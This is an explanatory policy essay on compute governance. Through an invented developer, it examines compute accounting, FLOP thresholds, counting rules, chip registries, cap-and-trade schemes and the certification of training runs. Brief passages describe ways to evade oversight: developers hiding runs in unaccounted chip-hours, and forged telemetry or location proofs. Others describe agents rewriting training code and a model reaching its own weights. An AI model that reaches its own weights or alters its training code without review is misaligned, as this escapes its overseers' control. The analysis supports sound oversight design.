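# How far a compute-governance body should reach into AI developers' routine operations

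## What a compute body is and what it might be asked to do

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI models. A compute body is any public, private or international institution that oversees how they use it. Governments already influence the supply of compute and who can get it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes subsidies for chip factories, publicly funded computing for academics, and bans on selling advanced chips to rival countries. A compute body would also examine what developers do with the chips they already have, though how closely it should do so is disputed.

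Consider an invented developer, Tarn, which owns a million AI chips. The size is realistic. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI at the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, and Anthropic probably above 1 million. (Owning them is a simplification, since both companies mostly rent.) In a single week Tarn trains its next model, runs several thousand experiments, serves its customers and lets its own AI agents write code. On average over the week, its chips divide like this:

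| What the chips do | Chips | H100-equivalent hours |
|---|---|---|
| Training run for the next model | 100,000 | 16.8 million |
| Experiments and other research jobs | 400,000 | 67.2 million |
| AI agents working inside the company | 180,000 | 30.2 million |
| Serving customers, and filters that check for misuse | 250,000 | 42.0 million |
| Idle | 70,000 | 11.8 million |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 168 million |

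The numbers are made up but close to figures outsiders have published. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that developers regularly disclose how they divide their compute. Its example disclosure gives 68 percent to research of all kinds, 25 percent to customers and misuse filters, and 7 percent to idle chips. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the training runs behind released models took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research spending on compute in 2024, and 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. Tarn's training run takes about 15 percent of its research chips.

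Everything in the table except the idle chips is a workload, meaning any job that runs on AI chips. A training run is the job, or series of jobs, that produces or changes a model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how the model responds. Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs. Tarn does this for customers and also for itself, since running an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps with little human direction) is inference too. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, combines training and inference. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the run adjusts the weights to favor whatever scored well. Making the attempts is inference, so chips that produce answers all week may be part of training the next model.

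The table counts hours, whereas people usually give the size of a training run in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. An H100-equivalent hour is one hour's work of an H100, and it lets an accountant add up different chips: Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) compares their peak speeds, so that one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. Getting from hours to FLOP takes one more number, the share of its peak speed that a chip actually achieves:

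$$\text{FLOP} = \text{chip-hours} \times 3600 \times \text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation}$$

Suppose Tarn's chips are all H100s, with a peak of about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, and the training run achieves 30 percent of that. The week's 16.8 million chip-hours then come to about $1.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and the run will pass $10^{26}$ in its sixth week. At 10 percent, which is plausible for reinforcement learning under Denain and Wu's assumptions, the same chips would pass it in the seventeenth week. Accurate reports of the same chip-hours can therefore differ threefold in FLOP, depending on the job.

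How much an outside body would need to know about this week depends on its purpose. For some purposes, the bottom row of the table is enough. For others, the body would need to know which experiments aimed to make models more capable, which model the agents ran on, and what Tarn allowed the agents to change. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log each workload with its user, chip type and time window. For research jobs, the log would also include the code, the datasets and, if an agent started the job, a pointer to that agent. A developer that kept such a log could answer nearly any question about its week, so it matters a great deal who else may read it.

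### Why regulators start from compute

A regulator could try to govern AI through data, algorithms or skilled people instead of compute. Sastry and colleagues compare all four and find compute the easiest to govern, because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable and its supply chain is concentrated.

Large-scale AI work is detectable because it needs thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that can cover several football fields and draw more than 100 megawatts. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that there were only about 140 data centres of that class in 2023. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm for free, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Compute is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up what each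 can do. The supply chain is concentrated because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build.

Ownership of AI chips is also uneven. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that all Chinese companies combined held just over 5 percent of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American cloud companies. That estimate leaves out smuggled chips, which an inspector would most want to count.

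All four properties belong to the hardware. A satellite photograph can show Tarn's buildings, but not whether the chips inside are being used to serve customers or train a successor model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) first addresses how to locate nearly all the chips, then how to verify that they aren't being used for forbidden work. The second step is much harder, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) criticizes existing policy instruments for assuming technical feasibility without demonstrating it.

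The properties may also be weakening. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points to a 32-billion-parameter model that volunteers trained over a global network open to anyone, and to distillation, in which a small model inherits much of a larger one's ability and can then run on private machines. Sastry and colleagues accept that any given level of ability gets cheaper every year, but reply that as long as adding compute keeps improving models, the most capable ones will need the most compute and so will stay in a few hands. That seems a good answer for a developer of Tarn's size but a poor one for a small group repeating last year's results. Several of the Sastry paper's co-authors worked at OpenAI, and Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call suspicion about this healthy in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, their own summary of the work.

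### Settling, certifying and supervising

A compute body might do any of three jobs, and people who argue about its powers often have different ones in mind.

Settling means fixing the accepted figure for compute used and, where there is a cap or allowance, counting that figure against it. Suppose the developer Tarn has an allowance of 2 billion H100-equivalent hours a quarter and declares 156 million for the week. The body checks the declaration by compute accounting (matching declared workloads and idle time against the total capacity of the known chips), accepts the figure and subtracts it from the allowance. The body does not need to judge what Tarn was training or why.

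To certify is to attest that a declared run or use of compute meets a stated condition. Tarn might declare that its training run will stay under $10^{26}$ FLOP, the kind of figure used in legal thresholds, and that it finished a fixed list of safety tests before starting. The body examines the evidence and answers yes or no. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a scheme that could work this way, in which developers notify a government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company that rents out the chips confirms the notification before granting access. Tarn owns its chips, so the body would have to confirm the notification itself.

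Supervising means watching, judging and, if necessary, directing a developer's continuing work. Suppose that on the Wednesday Tarn's agents stop writing test code and begin rewriting the software that will train the next model. A supervising body notices this, asks for an explanation, finds it inadequate, and tells Tarn to hold the work until a person has reviewed the changes. The week's totals are the same whether or not this happens, and Tarn has not broken any condition it declared. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 "to monitor model safety", which sounds closer to supervision than to bookkeeping.

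The boundaries are less firm than the definitions suggest. If Tarn's allowance covered only research, the body would have to decide which workloads were research before it could settle the account. If the condition on the training run were "adequate" testing instead of a fixed list of tests, the body would have to judge the tests to certify that the condition had been met.

### Four questions to ask of any arrangement

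Job titles are a poor guide to a body's reach. It is more useful to ask what the body sees, when it acts, what it must judge and what it can order. These questions don't come from any statute or paper, and their only purpose here is to compare arrangements.

How much a compute body can see, what it can do and when it checks are worth considering separately because each can vary without the others. An auditor based at Tarn might read every log but have no power except to publish a report, while an official who receives one number a month might have the power to cut off the electricity. A body that checks each week's account afterwards doesn't interrupt Tarn's researchers, but one that must approve each large job beforehand can delay them even if it never refuses.

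What the body must judge depends mostly on the rule it enforces. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines several proposals for slowing the arrival of more capable AI models and lists what a regulator would have to observe under each. If a rule reserves minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research, the regulator must see how the company classifies its compute. If a rule makes researchers use models that are some months old, the regulator must know which model they are using. The most ambitious rule caps the monthly chance of catastrophe. No instrument measures that danger, so the regulator must rely on outside assessors' estimates. Gan remarks that nobody has even measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. Rules that target the danger more directly depend more on assessors' opinions, so a body that wants to rely mainly on counting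 needs a rule about something countable.

A compute body's orders range from correcting a figure to stopping a job. At the extreme, Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that start a workload only after several parties, possibly including a regulator, have signed it cryptographically. They admit that this may look drastic and could give enormous power to everyone who holds a veto.

### What a narrow body may miss and what a broad one may cost

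The case against a narrow body begins with how many chips it would miss. In the table, a body that only certifies training runs would look at 100,000 of Tarn's chips and ignore the 580,000 that run experiments and agents. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that delaying only training runs lets better methods pile up unused, so that progress comes in a burst once runs are approved, and that someone may steal the methods in the meantime. He rates his confidence in these arguments as medium and writes as an advocate of slowing AI down, so a government that only wants to know who is training very large models could accept them without needing a broader body. Sastry and colleagues add a danger that exists whether or not one wants to slow AI down. A model that never leaves the company can still do harm, and may do it more easily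 there, because without precautions it could reach private code and even its own weights.

Another common objection, that dangerous models can be small, is a weaker argument for broad oversight than it first appears. AlphaFold 2 outperformed people at predicting protein structures with under $10^{23}$ FLOP of training, and researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and a single chip. A body that counted only large runs would miss both, but so would a body with staff inside every company of Tarn's size, because this work can happen anywhere. The objection is a reason to have other kinds of AI regulation alongside compute governance, but it has little bearing on how far a compute body should reach into developers' operations.

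However, a body with wide reach puts developers' secrets at risk, and this is the drawback they feel first. Sastry and colleagues note that some of the information regulators would ask for is confidential even within the company, where only a select group of employees can see it. Each outside reader adds another way for it to reach a competitor or a foreign government. A narrow body carries some of this risk too. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts, such as a data centre's location or capacity, could give away strategic information. Still, a rival would learn much less from a total of 168 million hours than from the code of 4,000 experiments.

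Most of Tarn's experiments will presumably endanger nobody, but a body that must understand each experiment before it goes ahead will slow them all. Tarn could afford a department to handle the paperwork, but a smaller company might not. This is one reason why critics of licensing, cited by Sastry and colleagues, expect it to shut out competitors and invite capture, in which regulated firms come to steer the regulator. The gravest worry is that whoever may direct the use of the largest concentrations of compute controls an important economic and political resource, and could use it to favour allies or suppress dissent. Heim and colleagues, who broadly favour governing compute, still write that "some things are better ungoverned".

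They propose that the rules limit from the start which kinds of control a body may use, what information it may request and which companies it covers, with judicial review and public reports as a check. Lifland's argument counts against such limits, because he holds that almost any rule on AI research fails if a developer can do the forbidden work on chips that nobody is effectively monitoring. He concludes that even a requirement to get approval before a training run depends on verifying how the company uses the rest of its compute. If he is right, a body set up only to certify Tarn's 100,000 training chips would soon be asking how the other 900,000 are used.

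## Counting compute and settling the account

The simplest way to cover all of Tarn's million chips at once is to draw up an account of their time. The body registers the chips and works out how many hours of work they could have done in the period. It then collects the developer's log of jobs and idle time, subtracts both, and treats whatever remains as unexplained:

$$\text{capacity} = \text{declared workloads} + \text{idle time} + \text{unexplained remainder}$$

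In one week Tarn's million H100s can supply 168 million chip-hours. Suppose the body adds up the logs and finds 147.8 million hours of declared jobs and 11.8 million idle hours. That leaves 8.4 million hours unaccounted for, or 5 percent, equivalent to 50,000 chips running all week. Crashed and restarted jobs, racks taken down for repair, and failures in the logging software could explain the gap, but so could a training run that Tarn left out of the log.

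The register matters most, because a chip that never entered it adds nothing to recorded capacity and so leaves no gap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a way to start without new hardware, in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Alternatively, a chip could prove roughly where it is by how quickly it answers signals from servers around the world, though anyone who extracted its secret key could fake the answer. The paper recommends tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to train one model across many sites. A register could begin with shipments from TSMC, which makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board.

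Much of the logging already happens. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that many large companies track compute by project and that cloud providers sell tools for doing so. But there is no common standard for comparing these records, as accounting principles let an investor compare two companies' books. CSET wants standards bodies such as NIST and ISO to write one. Chips also report their power draw, clock speed and temperature. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer for technical* proposes using these readings as a first layer of shared measurement, but concedes that an operator can forge them. The readings should be most useful for identifying idle time, because an idle chip draws much less power than a busy one. Proving that a log is true is harder and has its own methods.

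When a developer rents its chips, the bill provides a second record. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a method in which the cloud provider estimates the FLOP each customer used, adds up the customer's jobs and checks them against the hours it billed. The billed hours are usually accurate, since customers rarely pay for hours they didn't get and providers rarely forget to charge. A customer could still spread its work over several providers, so the method also depends on providers sharing information. Tarn owns its chips, so it has no such bill to check against.

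### Sizing a single run

The account can stay in chip-hours, but legal thresholds apply to the FLOP behind a particular model. The European Commission (2025) describes two ways to estimate that figure in its guidelines for general-purpose AI models. One multiplies chip-hours by peak speed and utilisation, as in the earlier sum for Tarn's week. The other uses the model's design. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters, or weights, on every piece of text,

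$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

where $C$ is the training compute in FLOP, $P$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens, the word-sized pieces of text that the model trains on. The six is the rough number of operations per parameter per token: two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. For a model that uses only some of its parameters on each token, $P$ covers just the active ones.

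Suppose Tarn's 100,000 training chips, each with a peak of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, reach 40 percent utilisation and run for 30 days, or about 2.59 million seconds:

$$10^{5} \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 2.59 \times 10^{6} \approx 1.04 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP}$$

A dense model with a trillion parameters, trained on 17.3 trillion tokens, gives the same answer by the second formula. The two figures come from different records, so a developer that falsifies one must make the other match. That is a good reason to require both, as Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend in a study for the European Commission's research centre. The two methods differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average in the estimates they compare, so they propose averaging the results. (Their main text asks for the geometric mean and their annex for the harmonic mean. With a gap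 of 1.4 the choice changes the answer by less than 2 percent.)

Utilisation is the weakest number in the hardware formula. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20 to 60 percent for large models, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that there is no simple way to deduce how fast a chip is computing, even with sensors attached. One of its options is for the verifier to assume that the declared work ran efficiently:

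$$\text{chip-hours explained} = \frac{\text{declared operations}}{\text{peak operations per hour} \times \text{assumed utilisation}}$$

The verifier deliberately assumes high utilisation so that a developer cannot claim its declared run was slow and use the spare hours for something else. But this can also make an inefficient run look like hidden work. Tarn's 30-day run took 72 million chip-hours at 40 percent utilisation. If the body assumes 50 percent, the run accounts for only 57.6 million of them, and a fifth are unexplained although Tarn has hidden nothing. A reinforcement learning job that achieved 10 percent would leave four fifths unexplained.

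Developers may have reason to understate or overstate a run's size. A developer close to a legal threshold wants the figure to be low, while one hiding a job wants its declared jobs to look large enough to account for all the computing hours used. Either lie is riskier if the governance body uses the same declared figure to apply the threshold and to account for those hours.

### How much a small gap can hide

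A million such chips at 40 percent utilisation perform about $1.3 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP in a year, so an unexplained 5 percent is about $6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls $10^{26}$ the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. Tarn's 5 percent would be enough for six training runs of $10^{26}$ FLOP or about sixty of $10^{25}$. Even the one week's gap of 8.4 million hours comes to $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which is above the EU threshold. Tarn would have to account for all but 0.8 percent of its capacity to rule out even one run of $10^{26}$ FLOP in a year, and all but 0.08 percent to rule out one of $10^{25}$.

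Estimates in FLOP are far less precise. The European Commission accepts an error of 30 percent, which is harmless when checking whether a run expected to reach $10^{26}$ has passed $10^{25}$. But for Tarn's one-month run, a 30 percent error is $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. This is the main reason to keep the account in chip-hours, which a body can establish by counting chips and hours, and to use FLOP only for individual models.

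These figures are upper limits on what a gap could hide. A training run needs many chips working together for weeks, so it would be hard to hide in ten-minute gaps on machines all over the company. The body can therefore learn a good deal by asking when and where the missing hours fell, without asking what any job was for. Fifty thousand chips in one building that go unexplained every night would justify a visit. Scattered gaps will become easier to exploit as training across dispersed chips improves, however, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls it a non-trivial task to show that too few unverified hours remain for a violation.

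### What counts towards a model

A developer can often keep a model's reported compute under a threshold without lying, by leaving out work that no rule requires it to count. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose seven principles to prevent this. They start by counting all the compute that a developer uses on a project, including abandoned versions, data preparation and any "teacher" model whose outputs trained the new one. Their example is DeepSeek-V3. Its developer reported direct costs of under 6 million dollars, which left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model from which V3 had learned.

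Their next two principles are exemptions. Developers needn't count the compute behind open models and datasets that they download for free, since it is often untraceable and anyone can build on the same downloads. A regulator may want to withhold this exemption from anything the developer itself released in, say, the previous six months. Otherwise, a company could publish a half-finished model and then leave out the compute already used to train it. Developers may also omit compute used only to reduce risks to society, such as filtering child abuse material out of the training data, so that they aren't penalised for taking precautions.

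The other four principles cover reporting and thresholds. Developers may estimate what they can't measure, such as the compute used to answer queries to another company's closed model. They must justify every estimate and exemption in an itemised report that an auditor can check. Cost and compute should trigger duties separately, because human-written data is expensive but uses no compute, while machine-written data is cheap and uses a lot. Regulators should revisit the rules regularly, perhaps every quarter or half-year.

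Others would count less. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data (training material written by a model), including samples the developer discards. It leaves out the training of a teacher model and experiments that help only through what people learn from them. Erben and colleagues also leave out the generation of synthetic data that could train other models. In the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre counts every computation that could have changed the model's output, which includes the teacher's training but not trial models that people examined and discarded.

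How much these choices matter is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose Tarn uses its $1.04 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP model as a teacher for a small, cheap one. In units of $10^{24}$ FLOP, the four sets of rules would count:

| Work behind the small model | Casper and colleagues | Keep the Future Human | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own training, with fine-tuning | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
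| Private text written by the teacher | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Trial versions that Tarn discarded | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training of the teacher | 104 | 104 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 116 | 12 | 8 |

The amounts are invented, but the fifteenfold spread comes from differences between the counting rules. The same model is under the EU's threshold by one count, just over it by another, and above $10^{26}$ by the remaining two.

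Erben and colleagues reasonably want a number that follows the model's abilities and treats a company that writes its own synthetic data the same as one that buys it. Casper and colleagues reply, in effect, that developers will move work into any activity that is exempt. Their argument seems stronger for a threshold that carries legal duties, because distillation is an obvious way to make a large run look small on paper. The drawback of their approach is double counting. If Tarn's teacher trains five small models, its $1.04 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP appears in all five totals, although the chips did the work only once.

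Per-model totals therefore can't add up to the account's total. The account records each chip-hour once, whichever model it served. It avoids having to decide which model's total should include basic research that helps several, a question that Casper and colleagues admit has no clean answer. It also doesn't need the exemption for safety work, which would require someone to judge whether a job did nothing for capabilities. Counting safety work against an allowance could discourage it, however, and a government that wants to avoid this will have to divide compute by purpose.

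When a developer fine-tunes its own model, or trains it further after it is finished, the European Commission adds that compute to the model's total. Another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. If Tarn published its large model, a rival could use $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to modify it and stay below that threshold, though the hours would still appear in the rival's own chip account.

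Finally, the body must convert compute on different chips into a common unit. The European Commission averages the chips' peak speeds and counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. An H100 can do roughly twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so the body has to choose which format to rate chips by. Peak speed also ignores memory. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points to chips from Groq, which build their memory into the processor and move data about 15 times as fast as Nvidia's B200. Such chips may serve customers far faster than their peak speeds suggest. If developers can trade allowances, the conversion table sets the exchange rates between chips, and developers will buy whichever chips it undervalues.

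### Registries and caps

The proposals for using such accounts differ in how much the body must know. A limit on making chips requires it to know the least. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Under its "Plan A", countries cap their total production of compute and robots, sell permits to the highest bidder and let companies trade them. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) observes that selling permits before anyone builds the hardware makes payment harder to evade. The permit system itself requires no log of what the chips do, though Plan A also monitors data centres for other reasons.

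Under Plan A, chip production may still grow fourfold a year, and *Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary on the scenario, quotes a cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents for the United States in 2032. If anyone tried to account for how that stock was used, a 5 percent gap would equal the work of 250 million H100s. The stock would also exclude consumer hardware, which Plan A leaves alone at first. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the plan would extend permits to consumer chips, or require a redesign that makes them useless for training, if production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level.

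A registry of existing chips would require somewhat more. Centre for Future Generations' *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management* proposes a Global Compute Registry, run by an international consortium. Owners of large clusters would report each cluster's location and capacity and any transfer of ownership, especially to a country outside the scheme. They would also verify the identity of anyone they let use the cluster, and report who the users are, the type of use, and its foreseeable risks. Location, capacity and ownership are enough for an inventory. Foreseeable risks are a matter of opinion, so if the consortium collected them, it would have to decide whether to believe what owners reported.

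Keep the Future Human would require whoever holds the hardware to report the total computation it performed, first to a national agency and later to an international one as well. It combines this with two caps, a total of $10^{27}$ FLOP for training a model, however long that takes, and a rate of $10^{20}$ FLOP per second for running one. Tarn's 100,000 training chips would need almost ten months to reach the training cap, while the cap on running a model is about what 100,000 H100s could do at peak. The body cannot check either cap from a company-wide total, because it has to know which hours of computation belonged to which model.

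*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) would cap only inference for consumers, since its authors fear that a limit on training would damage research. Each company would receive free allowances in proportion to the FLOP it uses, multiplied by an efficiency benchmark, and could sell or save what it didn't need. The paper models a company that weighs better performance against cost. If $k$ describes how quickly extra compute improves performance, $a$ is the cost of running one FLOP and $b$ the market price of an allowance for one, the company's best level of use falls from

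$$\left(\frac{k}{a}\right)^{\frac{1}{k+1}} \quad \text{to} \quad \left(\frac{k}{a+b}\right)^{\frac{1}{k+1}}$$

because every FLOP it uses is now one it can't sell. With $k = 1$ and a price equal to the running cost, use falls by 29 percent. If regulators hand out so many allowances that the price drops to nothing, use returns to where it began.

The model assumes that companies report honestly, and the paper's step-by-step framework goes from distributing allowances to trading and saving them without a step for checking the reported figures. This omission is serious because the price meant to discourage use also gives companies a reason to hide it. They would have reason to overstate their output to earn more free allowances, and to understate their use so that they consume fewer. The body would also have to separate consumer inference from other use, which it can't do from total hours.

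### What emissions trading gets right and where it fails

Emissions trading has an established procedure for this. In the EU's system, a plant monitors its emissions through the year, usually by multiplying the fuel it burns by a standard carbon factor. An accredited outside verifier checks the annual figure. The plant then surrenders one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide. If it has too few, it pays a penalty and still owes the missing allowances.

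The steps carry over easily, with chips in place of fuel and a rating in H100-equivalents in place of the carbon factor. Tarn's allowance is 2 billion hours a quarter. If every week resembles the one above, Tarn declares about 1.92 billion hours of work in 13 weeks and appears to have 79 million to sell. But if the body counts the unexplained hours as well, Tarn has used 2.03 billion and must buy 31 million. Counting every hour that Tarn can't show to be idle seems the better rule, since Tarn then gains nothing by leaving a job out of the log. It could cheat only by exaggerating its idle time or hiding chips.

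In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph argues for the comparison. Compute is easy to meter, and cloud companies already bill for it by the hour. Emissions under the EU's system have fallen by about 47 percent since it began in 2005, partly because of subsidies for renewable energy and other policies. Regulators issued too many permits early on and the price crashed, but they later tightened the cap. He proposes random audits and escalating penalties instead of watching every run.

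Carbon trading works because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm to the climate wherever it is emitted, so the market can put the cuts where they are cheapest. But as Christoph concedes, "Compute is not harm". The account records a FLOP the same way whether it is used for a weather forecast or to train a model that can break into computer networks. Even among AI jobs, $10^{26}$ FLOP in one run poses a different risk from the same amount spread over 10,000 small experiments.

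Trading can therefore leave the total unchanged while making the outcome more dangerous. If Tarn buys the allowances of ten smaller companies, it can train a much larger model than any of them could have. Saving allowances is a similar problem, because a developer can hold them back for three quarters and use them all in one burst of training in the fourth. Better algorithms also get more ability out of each FLOP every year, whereas the warming caused by a tonne of carbon dioxide doesn't increase as engineering improves.

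Christoph would fix the first fault by weighting permits for risk. Independent evaluations would set a multiplier, and a developer with weak safeguards would need more permits for the same run. This gives companies a reason to invest in safety, but the multiplier depends on a judgment about safeguards, so the body could no longer settle the account by counting alone. A separate ceiling on the size of any one run, alongside the cap on the total, would prevent the worst case of concentration and could still be checked by arithmetic, though it would not address a small run with a dangerous purpose. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues more generally that totals such as a model's training FLOP provide little information about compliance with finer rules. This is a good reason not to substitute a compute allowance for such rules, but a weaker objection to an allowance meant only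 to limit how fast the whole industry's use of compute can grow.

### What the body needs to see

To enforce an allowance on total use, the body needs an inventory of each chip's serial number, rating and location, with notice of every sale, lease and disposal. It also needs a log of how many chips were busy at each site and when, and enough evidence to check the idle time. It doesn't need Tarn's code or data, or to know the purpose of any job. It can do this work after the quarter ends, and it only needs the power to correct a figure, deduct allowances and impose a fine for a shortfall.

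The body still has to judge how to rate a new chip, what evidence to accept that chips were idle, and how large a gap warrants a visit. These are accounting decisions, and the body can publish the rules for them in advance.

To enforce a limit on single runs, the body must also know which chips worked together and which jobs contributed to the same model, so it needs a job-by-job log with the counting rules attached. Charging Tarn for the unexplained hours isn't enough, because Tarn may have used them for a forbidden run. The body has to find out what those 50,000 chips were doing or accept that it doesn't know.

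## Certifying a training run before, during and after

A body that wants to limit individual training runs could require Tarn to declare each large run before starting it. The body would still need the account of chip-hours to catch undeclared runs, but it would no longer have to work out afterwards what every large job had been. Suppose Tarn's next run is the one already sized at $1.04 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, using 100,000 chips for 30 days. Under a certification scheme, Tarn would file a declaration, wait for approval, submit to checks during the run and receive a certificate at the end. The information Tarn must reveal depends on what the body is supposed to certify.

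### Size, contents or safety

A size certificate attests that the run stayed under a given amount of compute. The body needs to know which chips took part and for how long. Unless the run was short, it also needs either the chips' utilisation or the model's design. Even at peak speed, 100,000 H100s take 11.6 days to perform $10^{26}$ FLOP, so a run on those chips that ended sooner must have stayed under that figure. Tarn's 30-day run may have exceeded it, so the body would also need the utilisation or the model's design.

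A code-and-data certificate attests that Tarn trained the model with the program and training material it declared. Before the run, Tarn can keep the files and give the body only a cryptographic hash of each one (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file). Afterwards, the body must check that those files produced the finished weights, for instance by re-running a sample of the training. That means letting an inspector, or a machine the inspector trusts, handle some of Tarn's most valuable secrets. Even then, the certificate would not show whether the model is dangerous, because Tarn could earn it by declaring a dataset on how to make viruses more infectious and training on exactly that.

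A safety certificate attests that the run was safe to carry out. To issue one for Tarn's run, the body needs to know what the model could do at each stage, what it could reach over the network during training, and how Tarn's staff would have responded if something had gone wrong. A month without incident isn't enough evidence, because a badly guarded run can end well by luck.

### Asking permission

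Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes how a duty to give notice could grow into a duty to get approval. At first the developer only has to tell the government that a large run is coming, and doesn't need its permission. Later the developer must also submit a risk assessment covering the abilities and dangers it expects, its protections against theft and its plans for testing. Outside assessors would comment on this document or carry out the assessment themselves. Finally, a regulator must approve the run, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments, and the run can't take place unless the regulator is assured that the risks are low enough.

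If Tarn were refused at this point, it would have to revise its plan and apply again, using its chips for other work in the meantime. Belfield also suggests a heavier sanction, in which governments could let only compliant companies accumulate the chips needed for frontier training. That would deter a company that is still buying chips, but not Tarn, which already has its million chips.

He expects the burden to be light because only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, each does so once or twice a year, and they already assess the risks internally. This was a fair description in September 2024. Two years later, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) points out in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI had a successor to GPT-6 Astra ready for release, and cancelled it, within a month of releasing the original. A regulator that had to approve every training run behind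 such releases would be reading applications all year, and would either need a large staff or start approving them as a matter of routine.

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally. He also wanted the government to be able to block models it considers unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that under his proposal the government could also block training when a model's abilities pass certain thresholds without a matching improvement in safeguards. Abilities and safeguards have no common unit, so whoever decides whether they match will have to use judgment.

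### Refusing by size alone

One way to spare the regulator that judgment is to ban runs above a fixed size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP. The coalition's authorities would have to approve and monitor runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, and smaller runs would need no permission. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that considers AI far beyond human ability likely to cause human extinction.

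Tarn's 100,000 chips would reach the monitored range in about four minutes and the prohibited range in about seven hours. Its planned run is a hundred times the limit, so the authorities could refuse it without reviewing Tarn's safeguards. For a run of $10^{23}$ FLOP, they would need grounds other than size to approve or refuse it.

The treaty would also forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025. At 40 percent utilisation, they would take 18 days to perform $10^{22}$ FLOP and five years to perform $10^{24}$, so an unmonitored cluster could complete an unapproved run but probably not a prohibited one. Inspectors would initially have ongoing physical access to the chips in monitored facilities. Their first task would be to determine whether the chips were training new models or only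 running existing ones.

Belfield disagrees most deeply with Scher and colleagues about whether anyone can certify a training run as safe. Belfield's regulator reads the developer's case and decides whether the risks are acceptable. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how to make very advanced AI share human values, "including regulators or an international standards body". On that view, a regulator who approved Tarn's run as safe would be guessing, and a limit on the size of runs would be the better rule because it doesn't depend on knowing which runs are safe.

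That argument is persuasive for models well beyond today's, but the treaty sets its limit lower. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, both public by 2025, took roughly $4 \times 10^{24}$ and $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, so under the treaty nobody could train their equals again. Scher and colleagues defend the low limit by arguing that nobody knows at what scale danger begins. They also accept that the treaty would mean giving up useful abilities and would impose costs on industry.

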